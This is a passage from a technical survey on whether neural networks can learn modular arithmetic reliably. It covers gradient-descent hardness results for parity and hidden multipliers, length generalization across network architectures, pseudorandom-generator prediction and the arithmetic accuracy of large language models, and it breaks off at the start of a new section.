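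Wrong guesses do the attacker little harm, because the attacker can detect them by computing b − a·s on known examples, with the guessed secret as s. With q = 251, the results have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is right and about 72 if it is wrong. Alfarano and colleagues generate 15,000 guesses for the hardest part of the secret after each round of training, and they need only one to be right.

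A successful attack is weak evidence that a network can do modular arithmetic. Stevens and colleagues found that their attack worked best when most of the sums did not wrap around the modulus, and concluded that the models "are not yet learning modular arithmetic".

The attacker collects a few hundred bits from thousands of predictions, each of which may contribute only a small fraction of a bit. A prover working modulo a 31-bit prime, however, has to get all 31 bits of every number right. An output known only to be within 0.5% of the modulus gives fewer than seven of those bits.

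## Why is modular arithmetic hard to learn by gradient descent?

Neural networks can represent modular addition and multiplication exactly, so the hard part is finding suitable weights by training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, so it needs small changes that improve the network slightly. In modular arithmetic, there may be hardly any such changes until the network already does most of the calculation. The clearest example is arithmetic modulo 2.

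### Parity

The parity of a list of bits is their sum modulo 2, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In the standard learning problem, a network has to learn from random examples to compute the parity of the bits at a fixed, secret set of d positions. If the secret positions are 1 and 3, the answer for 1011 is 1 + 1 = 0 (mod 2).

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, which is wide enough to represent every such parity. The network learned less in a given number of steps as d increased, and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing.

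The reason is that the gradient barely depends on which subset is the right one. There are 2^d possible subsets, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. Now take one parameter of the network, and let g(x) be the rate at which the output for input x changes with that parameter. With squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with g. But no single function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with each other. If parities take the values 1 and −1, the squared correlations of g with all 2^d of them add up to at most the average of g². The average parity therefore gets at most a 2^d-th of that total, which gives

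variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2^d

Here G² is the average of g² summed over all parameters, and the variance measures how much the gradient differs from one target parity to another. The bound holds for any architecture. For d = 30, it limits the typical difference to at most about G/33,000. A gradient computed from n examples has random noise of roughly G/√n, so the network would need about a billion examples per step, as many as there are inputs, before this difference could be distinguished from the noise.

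Learning theorists had reached a similar conclusion earlier by studying statistical queries. A statistical query algorithm learns only from averages over all inputs, such as the average answer when the first bit is 1, and each average comes with a small error. Nearly all such averages are almost the same for every hidden parity, so the algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. Gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is an algorithm of this type, because a gradient is an average.

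A statistical-query bound therefore limits only learning from averages, not learning from individual examples. Each example of a hidden parity is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than d examples.

Real training falls in between, since it computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a small gradient variance doesn't prove that such training must fail. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, though this didn't help the ordinary network in the experiment.

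### Multiplying by a hidden constant

Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, extended the argument to larger moduli. Their target is the function x → ax mod p, where a is a hidden constant and the network receives only x. These functions are not perfectly uncorrelated. For a large prime, x and 2x modulo p have a correlation of about 0.5. For two random constants, however, the correlation is typically only about 1/√p. This is enough to prove a weaker version of the parity bound:

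variance of the gradient ≤ C · G² · log p/√p

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on p or the network.

The bound on training time follows from this. At any given parameter values, the gradient lies within about p^(−1/6) of a fixed value for all but a fraction, about p^(−1/6), of the possible constants. If the computed gradients can be off by that much, each step can distinguish only that fraction of constants from the rest. Training therefore needs substantially more than about p^(1/6) steps, up to factors that depend on log p and the network.

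How much this means depends on the size of the prime. Takhanov and colleagues also measured the variance for primes between 300 and 3,000 and found that it fell faster than they could prove, roughly as 1/p. If that held in general, the same reasoning would give p^(1/3) steps. Without the extra factors, the two bounds are:

| Size of the prime | Proved: p^(1/6) steps | If the variance falls as 1/p: p^(1/3) steps |
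|---|---|---|
| 31 bits | 36 | 1,300 |
| 61 bits | 1,150 | 1.3 million |
| 64 bits | 1,600 | 2.6 million |
| 255 bits | 6 × 10¹² (about 2⁴²) | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The theorem rules out almost nothing for the 31-bit primes in newer proof systems, since one pass through 10 million sums, at 250 per step, already takes 40,000 steps. For a 255-bit prime, the bound is 6 trillion steps, which is too many to run in practice. Gradient descent compares poorly with ordinary software, which can find the constant from a single example with x ≠ 0 by dividing the answer by x.

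Takhanov and colleagues also trained networks to output just the last bit of ax mod p. The networks had 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, and each sample had 5,000 examples, with 30% used for testing. Training succeeded less often as the prime got longer. In another experiment, they trained a single network to output all the bits of the product, using 20-bit and 40-bit primes, and training failed for the 40-bit primes.

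A companion paper, *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023), proves the same kind of bound for discrete logarithms to a hidden base in groups with a prime number of elements, again only for the last bit of the answer. The bound holds even in groups where logarithms are easy to compute, such as the integers modulo 11 under addition. There, the logarithm of 3 to the base 2 is the number of 2s that add up to 3. Dividing 3 by 2 modulo 11 gives 7, since 7 × 2 = 14 ≡ 3 (mod 11). In such a group, the problem is multiplication by a hidden constant, the inverse of the base. A compact network can compute the answer for any fixed base, so the obstacle must lie in the training.

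The bound becomes much stronger when there are many hidden constants. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) applies it to Learning with Errors, where the secret is a list of numbers. For parameters from real applications, the variance is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. This assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over all remainders. If they come from a narrower range, the bound is much weaker and the gradient may carry useful information. This is consistent with the success of attacks that first shrink the inputs.

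### Tests on small primes

*Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication* (Lauter, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of learning a hidden multiplier s. The first, circular regression, uses no neural network. It treats s as a real number, places the examples on a circle, and adjusts s by gradient descent until the predicted angles match. The loss has one deep minimum at the correct s and shallow local minima everywhere else. The gradient is largest near the deep minimum, where small steps would be best, so Lauter and colleagues divided the learning rate by the gradient instead of multiplying the two.

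With their chosen settings, circular regression found s in 99 of 140 trials (71%), with 12 to 16 successes in 20 trials for each of seven primes between 251 and 222,553. Each trial had up to p steps, and the program checked the current guess after each one. Guessing p times at random, with repeats allowed, would find s in 63% of trials. For p = 115,301, the 12 successful runs took a median of about 55,000 steps, while trying every number in order takes about 58,000 attempts on average and never fails. Lauter and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't consistently improve much on exhaustive search. A lower learning rate did better on the three smallest primes, with 51 successes in 60 trials, so the gradient was of some use there.

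Their second method was a transformer that read x and wrote sx mod p as digits in a small base. As p grew from 83 to 293, accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to around 40–60%. Accuracy on new inputs was mostly 0%. Across a range of primes, multipliers and bases, the average error was 30% to 33% of p, which is about what random answers would give and worse than the 25% from always answering p/2.

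Takhanov and colleagues' theorem can't explain these failures, since p^(1/6) is only about 2.5 for p = 251. A shortage of data is a more likely cause. With s fixed, there are only 251 possible examples modulo 251, and the network has to infer the whole pattern from some of them. The complete multiplication table may be easier to learn than a single row, because its rows share a structure. Nguyen's transformer learned the whole table modulo 113 from 30% of its entries.

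### Hidden constants and known operations

All these bounds concern targets with a hidden parameter, and they show that the gradients for different possible targets are nearly alike. The arithmetic in a proof protocol has no hidden parameter. The prover and the verifier apply a public rule to two numbers, and a network doing this work would receive both as inputs. There is only one target, so there is no variance between targets to measure, and the theorems don't apply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise note that parity isn't hard if the subset is known in advance, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

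The bounds are good news for cryptographers because they apply to attacks on Learning with Errors, where the secret is hidden. They don't show that a network can't learn to multiply in a 255-bit field.

Known operations can still be hard to learn, for a related reason. In a sum of N random terms modulo q, knowing any N − 1 of the terms leaves all q answers equally likely, so a network that ignores even one term can't beat guessing. But in ordinary addition, a network that uses most of the terms gets close to the answer, and training can improve it from there.

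### Why transformers find sensitive functions hard

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives an argument that needs no hidden parameter. It uses a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, this is 1 for the function that returns the first bit, about √n for a majority vote, and n, the maximum, for the parity of all the bits. Modular sums are like parity in this respect, because changing any one term to a different remainder always changes the answer.

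Attention averages over positions, so one bit among n may shift the result by only about 1/n. To turn this small shift into a different answer, a transformer needs very large weights or must rely on layer normalization, which rescales vectors and can greatly magnify small differences. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long enough inputs, even tiny random changes to the parameters of a transformer that computes parity substantially alter its predictions. The right weights therefore lie in a very narrow region of low loss, which training can easily miss.

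In tests on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the valley for parity narrowed steadily as the inputs grew longer. For the majority vote and the first bit, it was far wider and hardly changed. In 39 successful training runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly when the network entered a narrow valley.

The theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs, so it doesn't identify the length at which learning becomes hard. It also covers only functions of bits with a single output, and it describes the shape of the loss without proving how training behaves on it. High sensitivity doesn't make learning impossible at practical lengths, since Saxena and colleagues' transformers added 256 terms modulo 257 with 95.8% exact-match accuracy, but it does suggest why the training recipe matters so much.

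### Easier examples first

One remedy is a curriculum, which starts training with easier examples or mixes them in. Parity over a hidden subset of 15 input bits shows why this can work. If each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, no single bit is correlated with the parity. But if each bit is 1 only 5% of the time, the parity is even in 61% of examples where a given bit of the subset is 0 and in only 39% of those where it is 1. Bits outside the subset make no difference. A few hundred examples in which a given bit is 1 are enough to tell whether that bit is in the subset, and gradient descent can use the same difference.

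Sparse training sums, in which many terms are zero, similarly help networks learn modular addition. They make the inputs easier, while the auxiliary modulus makes the target easier. Kikuchi and colleagues cite work by Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proving that curricula help with learning parity.

### Training on the intermediate steps

Another remedy is to train the network on intermediate results as well as final answers. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied the parity of k hidden bits out of d. They proved that if training uses only the final answers, and the gradients may contain tiny worst-case errors, no gradient method can find the hidden bits within a certain polynomial number of steps. They then split the task into a tree of two-bit parities, added the error at every step of the tree to the loss, and gave each step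 the correct results of the earlier ones during training. They proved that a one-layer transformer trained this way can learn any such parity in a single gradient update.

The change works because each step requires a much smaller search. A set of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ subsets but only 4,950 pairs, and a pair has a clearly visible effect on the correct intermediate result. It also helps that a fixed function in the network computes the parity of two bits from their average, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

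This doesn't help a codebreaker, because writing down the intermediate results requires knowing the hidden subset. In public arithmetic nothing is hidden, so ordinary software can produce any number of correct running totals. Each step of a long modular sum is then an addition of two terms, which small networks learn well. Hahn and Rofin's theory also supports this approach. If a transformer outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new output depends only on the previous output and one new bit. In their experiments, the valley stayed wide even for inputs of about 300 bits. With this approach, the model writes out the steps during use as well as training, as in a chain of thought.

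The intermediate results can also be useful in training alone. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied products of two four-digit integers. This is ordinary multiplication, but each digit of the answer is a sum reduced modulo 10. For 12 × 34, the running totals are:

- units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
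- hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4

A two-layer transformer trained on 80,800 products got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It learned the digits at both ends but never the middle digits, which depend on the most partial products. A 12-layer model did no better.

Bai and colleagues then added a second term to the loss. For each digit, a linear readout from inside the network had to predict the running total, such as the 10 in the tens column above. With this change alone, the two-layer model got 99% of products right without writing out any steps. Another method, which trained the model on written steps and gradually removed them, got all 1,000 test products right. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

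The same small architecture went from 1% to 99% accuracy, so its size was not the problem. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to this task. A product modulo a large prime p would require different intermediate values, because reducing modulo p after the multiplication affects every digit.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the long-range dependencies blamed for making multiplication hard come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid, where long multiplication needs only repeated steps between neighboring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for a single step in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, with rounding after every step, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair,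 including 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

However, much of the computation was done before training began. The grid contained all the partial products, and each cell came with cos(πv), which is 1 when its number v is even and −1 when v is odd, so the network received the reduction modulo 2 as an input. Five other designs, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly from the same inputs but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

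## Does a learned procedure still work on longer inputs and new moduli?

You can add a thousand numbers modulo 7 while remembering only one remainder between 0 and 6. Each step adds the next number and takes the remainder again, and the same rule works for a million numbers. A network that learned this rule from short sums could add much longer ones, an ability called length generalization. Many trained networks instead use methods that fail on inputs slightly longer than the longest one in training.

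### Running totals and shortcuts

A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time, can compute a running total modulo q. A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads one token at a time, and it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, with the same weights at every step. A transformer processes all tokens at once in a fixed number of layers, so a six-layer transformer can't carry out 40 additions one after another.

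Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* as a solution that needs far fewer layers than the automaton needs steps, and prove that every finite automaton has one. For sums, the simplest shortcut adds neighboring terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Each doubling of the length needs another layer, so eight terms take three layers and 1,024 terms take ten.

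A different shortcut takes only one layer. Attention averages the terms, and the perceptron converts that average to the remainder of their total. But training on short sums covers only the totals they can reach. With 40 terms modulo 5, the total is at most 160, while 500 terms can add up to 2,000. In Liu and colleagues' general construction of this kind, the perceptron's width must grow in proportion to the input length.

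In experiments, transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata and did poorly on input lengths that were absent from training.

### Recurrent networks against transformers

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared architectures by training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. In two of the tasks, the network had to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 5. The training inputs had up to 40 tokens and the test inputs had 41 to 500. These are the exact-match accuracies, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of ten random starting points, where guessing scores 20%:

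| Network | Without brackets | With brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 100.0% | 41.3% |
| LSTM (an RNN with gated memory) | 100.0% | 59.2% |
| RNN with a stack | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| RNN with a memory tape | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Transformer | 24.2% | 32.5% |

Brackets make the task harder because the network has to store an unfinished result for each open bracket. There can be arbitrarily many of these results, so the network needs memory that can grow, such as a stack, rather than a fixed number of states.

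The transformer's score is the best from five position encodings, which mark each token's place in the input. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the encodings cause the failure because longer inputs give them values not seen in training. On a separate string-reversal task, the first layer's output looked completely different at length 150 than at length 40.

The RNNs seem to have learned the right procedure. On parity, the hidden states of one RNN formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last bit. However, Delétang and colleagues don't claim their networks work at every length, and they note that small numerical errors in the state may accumulate. A sum-check prover with 20 variables must add 524,288 terms for its first message, about a thousand times the length of the longest input tested here.

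### When only the last digits matter

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, kept the number of terms at two and made the numbers themselves longer. They trained transformers on decimal numbers of up to five digits. For multiplication, the second number had at most three digits throughout. With the position encoding that worked best overall, the accuracies were:

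| Task | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 100 | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Addition modulo 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Multiplication modulo 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication modulo 1,000 | 100% | 97.9% | 82.6% |

For addition modulo 101 or 128, no model learned even the five-digit sums, and going up to 14 layers didn't help.

The difference comes from how the modulus relates to base 10. For example, 12,345 + 67,890 = 80,235. Modulo 100, the answer is just the last two digits, 35, so the network needs only the 45 and the 90. Modulo 101, the answer is 41. Changing the first number to 22,345 leaves the answer modulo 100 at 35 but changes the answer modulo 101 to 42. Every digit matters modulo 101, and a longer number has digits in positions that the network never saw in training. In base 101, 101 would be the easy modulus and 100 a hard one. The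 successes in the table are therefore evidence that the networks can find and combine the last few digits, but not that they can divide by a modulus.

Results for multiplication were more mixed. Modulo 101, models learned the five-digit products but consistently failed on longer ones. Modulo 128, they were less accurate than modulo 100 but generalized partly to longer numbers. This partial generalization may be because 10⁷ is a multiple of 128, so only the last seven digits affect the answer.

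Position encoding matters too. In ordinary addition, the best model with absolute positions got 3.1% of six-digit sums right, while the best one with relative positions, which encode the distance between tokens, got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right. Jelassi and colleagues also found that, in ordinary multiplication, including just 50 products of 35-digit numbers among 5,000 training examples raised accuracy at 35 digits to nearly 100%. But this didn't help at the lengths in between, and adding examples of even lengths helped only at even lengths, so the network had not learned one rule for all lengths.

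### Linear recurrent networks

Ordinary RNNs are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before. Linear RNNs such as Mamba and DeltaNet get around this by updating the state h with

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where the matrix A and the vector B depend only on the current token. A computer can combine such steps in any grouping and so process a long input in parallel.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) show in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that the eigenvalues of a linear RNN's transition matrix A determine what the network can track. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches, shrinks or flips a vector along one of its special directions. Parity needs only a single number h as its state, which switches between 0 and 1 each time the network reads a 1. The update replaces h with 1 − h, so it multiplies h by −1 and adds 1,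 but the standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet allow only factors from 0 to 1. On a long run of ones, their state therefore moves in one direction and levels off, until the states for odd and even counts are identical at the computer's limited precision. The paper proves that no finite-precision linear RNN whose eigenvalues are all real and non-negative can compute parity at every length.

A negative factor is still not enough for most moduli, because counting modulo m requires complex eigenvalues unless m is a power of 2. Rotations have complex eigenvalues, and as in the Fourier algorithm, reading x can rotate the state by the angle 2πx/m. With a factor of −1, DeltaNet's matrix is a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation. One layer with two reflections per token can therefore add modulo any m, and so can two layers with one reflection each. *DeltaProduct* (2025) builds several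 reflections into each step. On 8,192 tokens, a layer takes about 0.006 seconds with one reflection per token and 0.020 seconds with four.

Grazzi and colleagues tested the change on inputs of 40 to 256 tokens after training on 3 to 40. They report accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. If guessing is right 20% of the time, as in Delétang and colleagues' version of the task, the best of three runs on modular arithmetic without brackets correspond to these exact-match accuracies:

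| Network | Eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | Eigenvalues from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 28% | 39% |
| DeltaNet | 45% | 98% |

A transformer scored 22%. On parity, both linear RNNs, Mamba and DeltaNet, improved from chance to a perfect score. Mamba gained less on modular arithmetic because its matrices are diagonal and can't produce rotations. Even the improved DeltaNet got about 2.3% of answers wrong without brackets, and it scored only 41% with them.

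*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that some linear RNNs with only non-negative eigenvalues can still recognize certain periodic patterns, such as repetitions of abab. They can do this because the matrices for a and b can combine into a rotation even if neither is a rotation itself. This doesn't help when the same token repeats, as in parity, and DeltaNet's matrices don't have the required form.

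Linear RNNs also have a problem with precision. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) analyzes the simple case in which A is the same at every step. A small disturbance of the state then affects the output j steps later through the jth power of A, so the learned eigenvalues determine how the model behaves beyond the training length. If the task needs an eigenvalue of 1 and training finds 0.999, the signal falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. Errors in angle also accumulate. Modulo 257, a sum of 524,288 terms is correct only if the accumulated error stays below 0.7 degrees. If all errors go in the same direction, each step may be off by at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ radians, which is finer than single precision.

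Better state tracking is also useful outside arithmetic. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), DeltaNets with negative eigenvalues learned to follow permutations through traces of Python sessions that rarely showed the current state. Transformers failed even when the traces showed it often. But a linear RNN's fixed-size state limits how much it can recall from earlier in its input, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026).

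### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers again and again, so it can make more passes over a longer input. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two designs on the repeated step

s → s·x + 1 modulo M

with a new multiplier x each time. This is a step of Horner's rule with the coefficient 1. The training inputs had at most 12 tokens, a starting value and up to 11 multipliers, and the networks received feedback only on the final answer. Liang and colleagues report for each modulus whether the network succeeded on longer inputs:

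| Design | Prime moduli 11, 19, 29 | Composite moduli 25, 30, 35, 40, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| As many passes as tokens | only 11 | all five |
| Number of passes set separately | none | all except 50 |

Composite moduli are easier because the result can stop depending on earlier values. Modulo 50, for example, multiplying by 10 and later by 5 erases the starting value s, because (10s + 1) × 5 + 1 = 50s + 6, which is 6 for every s. A network can therefore often get the right answer using only the last few steps. With a prime modulus and nonzero multipliers, every earlier value continues to affect the result, which is also why a single error in Horner's rule carries through to the final answer.

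To see why these networks eventually fail, Liang and colleagues studied a related task, following a chain of links between 100 items. The first design, again trained on up to 12 tokens, got 42 of 64 answers right at 20 tokens and none of 64 at 30. Once it made an error, it never recovered permanently. Longer inputs also made individual steps less reliable. At 30 tokens, the first error came on average around the seventh pass, well within the number of steps the network had handled in training.

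In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) avoid this decay by making every intermediate result discrete. Their network counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, replaces each with its value, and repeats this until no brackets remain. Training forces the bracket-counting weights to be −1, 0 or 1, and every result becomes a single definite token, so small errors don't carry over to the next pass.

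They trained a version with 924 parameters on sums and products modulo 10, with brackets nested one or two deep. All ten training runs succeeded. For comparison, they trained standard looped transformers in the same way, with three position encodings. Most of those runs didn't even learn the training depths, and the few that did gave these accuracies, where guessing scores 10%:

| Network | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
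|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues' design | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard, learned positions | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Standard, rotary positions | 73% | 18% | 0% |
| Standard, FIRE positions | 100% | 23% | 3% |

The new design also got all 100 expressions right at each depth from 3 to 30, and the longest expression had 18,085 tokens. By the 3/n rule, 2,800 correct answers imply an error rate below about 1 in 1,000.

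This reliability depends on a design made for the task. The input must have brackets around every operation, and the network ignores the order of the two numbers in each operation, so it couldn't tell 3 − 2 from 2 − 3. It also learns each operation as a lookup table, which is easy modulo 10, but a table for all pairs modulo the 31-bit KoalaBear prime would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ entries.

### Predicting number generators

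A linear congruential generator produces a sequence of seemingly random numbers by repeating the step x → ax + c modulo m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* describes transformers that learned to predict the next number from the earlier ones, without being told a or c. The test sequences used values of a and c that did not appear in training.

The researchers trained a two-layer model with a fixed modulus for each power of 2 from 2¹⁶ to 2³². The models reached 100% accuracy when given enough earlier numbers as context. The amount of context needed grows roughly as m^(1/4), where m is the modulus, so it is about 16 times as large for 2³² as for 2¹⁶.

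A small example shows how the method works. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, the sequence starting at 0 is

0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1

and then repeats. The last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1, and the last two digits repeat every four steps. To predict the 6, a model can look back four places to the 2 and copy its last two digits, which leaves only the first digit to work out. A one-layer model for m = 2,048 did this with steps of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its accuracy jumped each time the context became long enough for the next power of 2.

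Unseen moduli were harder. A six-layer model trained on 32,768 moduli between 1,024 and 65,536 could handle new ones up to 65,536, but the reported context lengths are those needed to reach only 60% accuracy. The model first estimates the modulus from the largest number it has seen so far. The base used for its tokens also mattered, as it did for Jelassi and colleagues. The model did better on moduli that were powers of 2 when its tokens were digits in base 256, and better on powers of 3 in base 243.

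We can learn little about prime fields from these results, because the copying method relies on small factors of the modulus. The tests also used only sequences that run through all m numbers before repeating. For a prime modulus, this requires a = 1, so the generator just adds c at each step, with no multiplication.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers with up to 50 million parameters on generators that scramble their output by shifting, rotating and cutting off bits. The models made near-perfect predictions for moduli up to 2²², even when each output was a single bit. The context length they needed grew as the square root of the modulus.

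### What the proofs assume

All the accuracies above are measurements, and they hold only up to the lengths tested. Several of the same papers also contain proofs:

| Work | Theorem | Lengths | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Some transformer simulates any given finite automaton | Any length, but the number of layers grows with its logarithm | Suitable weights, with no guarantee that training finds them |
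| Grazzi and colleagues | Some one-layer linear RNN adds modulo m | Every length, with the same network | Suitable weights, as above |
| Ito and colleagues | A hand-built network evaluates true/false formulas | Every depth | Brackets around every operation |
| Back de Luca and colleagues | Training finds exact binary addition and multiplication | A number of bits fixed in advance | Infinite width, a large ensemble and specially structured examples |

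Only the last of these is a theorem about exact learning. Back de Luca and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a theory of extremely wide networks whose parameters barely change during training and whose average output can be calculated with a formula. They prevent the rules learned from the training examples from interfering with one another. With this interference prevented, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically.

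The theorem also covers an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which subtracts one number from another and jumps to another line of the program if the result is negative. Programs that use only this instruction can compute anything a computer can, including remainders. To reduce 20 modulo 7, for example, a program subtracts 7 until it gets −1, then adds 7 back to get 6. A network that executes the instruction exactly could therefore do modular arithmetic, but someone would have to supply the program.

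None of the four theorems covers a trained network of finite size doing modular arithmetic. Ito and colleagues' trained network comes closest to being covered. There are only 200 innermost expressions modulo 10, one for each pair of digits and each of the two operations. If the network evaluates all of them correctly, counts brackets exactly and leaves the rest of the input unchanged, it must be correct at every nesting depth.

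## Can written steps, code or repeated queries make a model reliable?

Unlike small networks, large language models can write out intermediate results, run a program, or answer the same question several times. There seem to be no published figures for the latest models on modular arithmetic, where every product also needs a division. Tests on long sums and products of ordinary integers are the closest substitute.

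### Long sums and products

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two random numbers and write only the answer. They tried 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made mistakes at 20 digits.

Many of the errors were misalignments, in which the model shifted one number by a digit or more. Others occurred at close carries, which are columns that add up to 9 or 10. The model carried from a 9 or failed to carry from a 10. These two kinds of error made up 63% of GPT-5's errors and 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's. The carry errors looked largely like independent random mistakes. A 100-digit sum has about 20 close carries, so an error rate of 2% per close carry would leave only 67% of such sums correct.

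Small models do worse at multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five of them on products of up to three by four digits, again without written steps. Between 25% and 61% of the answers were exactly right. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1% on average, so most were near misses, like those of the small modular networks. According to *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits predicts accuracy well, so round numbers are easier than random ones.

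Current models that reason before answering are far more accurate. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten models on 220 problems, with 20 at each length and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. These are the numbers of exact answers for six of them, all with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 2 to 20 digits (of 120) |
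|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The open models mostly failed by running out of tokens, which is easy to notice. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were harder to spot because their wrong replies were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as the right ones. These wrong replies had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

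Twenty digits are enough for the 64-bit Goldilocks field, but a 255-bit prime has 77 digits. 120 correct products only put a model's error rate below about 2.5% for this mix of lengths. On sums, GPT-6.1 Sol got three wrong in 28,800 columns, an estimated error rate of roughly one per 10,000 columns. A sum-check prover that carried out each operation separately would need an error rate of about one in 160 million.

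More reasoning doesn't always help. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without reasoning and only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on the other 217. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemini model on its highest thinking setting used 21 times as many tokens as on its lowest and did worse on some tasks.

### Errors over long runs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models can keep a running total. Each model received a list that gave every word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it saw one word and had to add that word's number to the total. The larger models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce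 that many failures.

The error rate rose during the run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the earlier turns of the conversation. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and even models with over 200 billion parameters showed this effect. Hiding all but the last few turns helped considerably. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

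Reasoning also helped models add many numbers in one turn. No model that Sinha and colleagues tested could reliably add more than about six numbers without reasoning. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error per 10,000 steps, which is close to GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate per column, although the tasks differ.

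Mohsenvand proves that if a model can read all its earlier steps at each new step, no finite set of tests can establish that it is exact. Mohsenvand constructs a model that looks up the right answer at every step but also has an attention head that raises a wrong answer's score by an amount that grows with the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, one can choose the model's weights so that this amount is too small to matter at every tested length but causes an error at a greater one.

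If each step uses only a small, fixed part of the work, the number of possible cases is finite and one can test them all. In Mohsenvand's system, a model with 0.8 billion parameters does long addition and multiplication, reading three cells of a worksheet at a time. Only 2,446 different three-cell inputs can occur. The system got all 220 problems right.

### A million steps without an error

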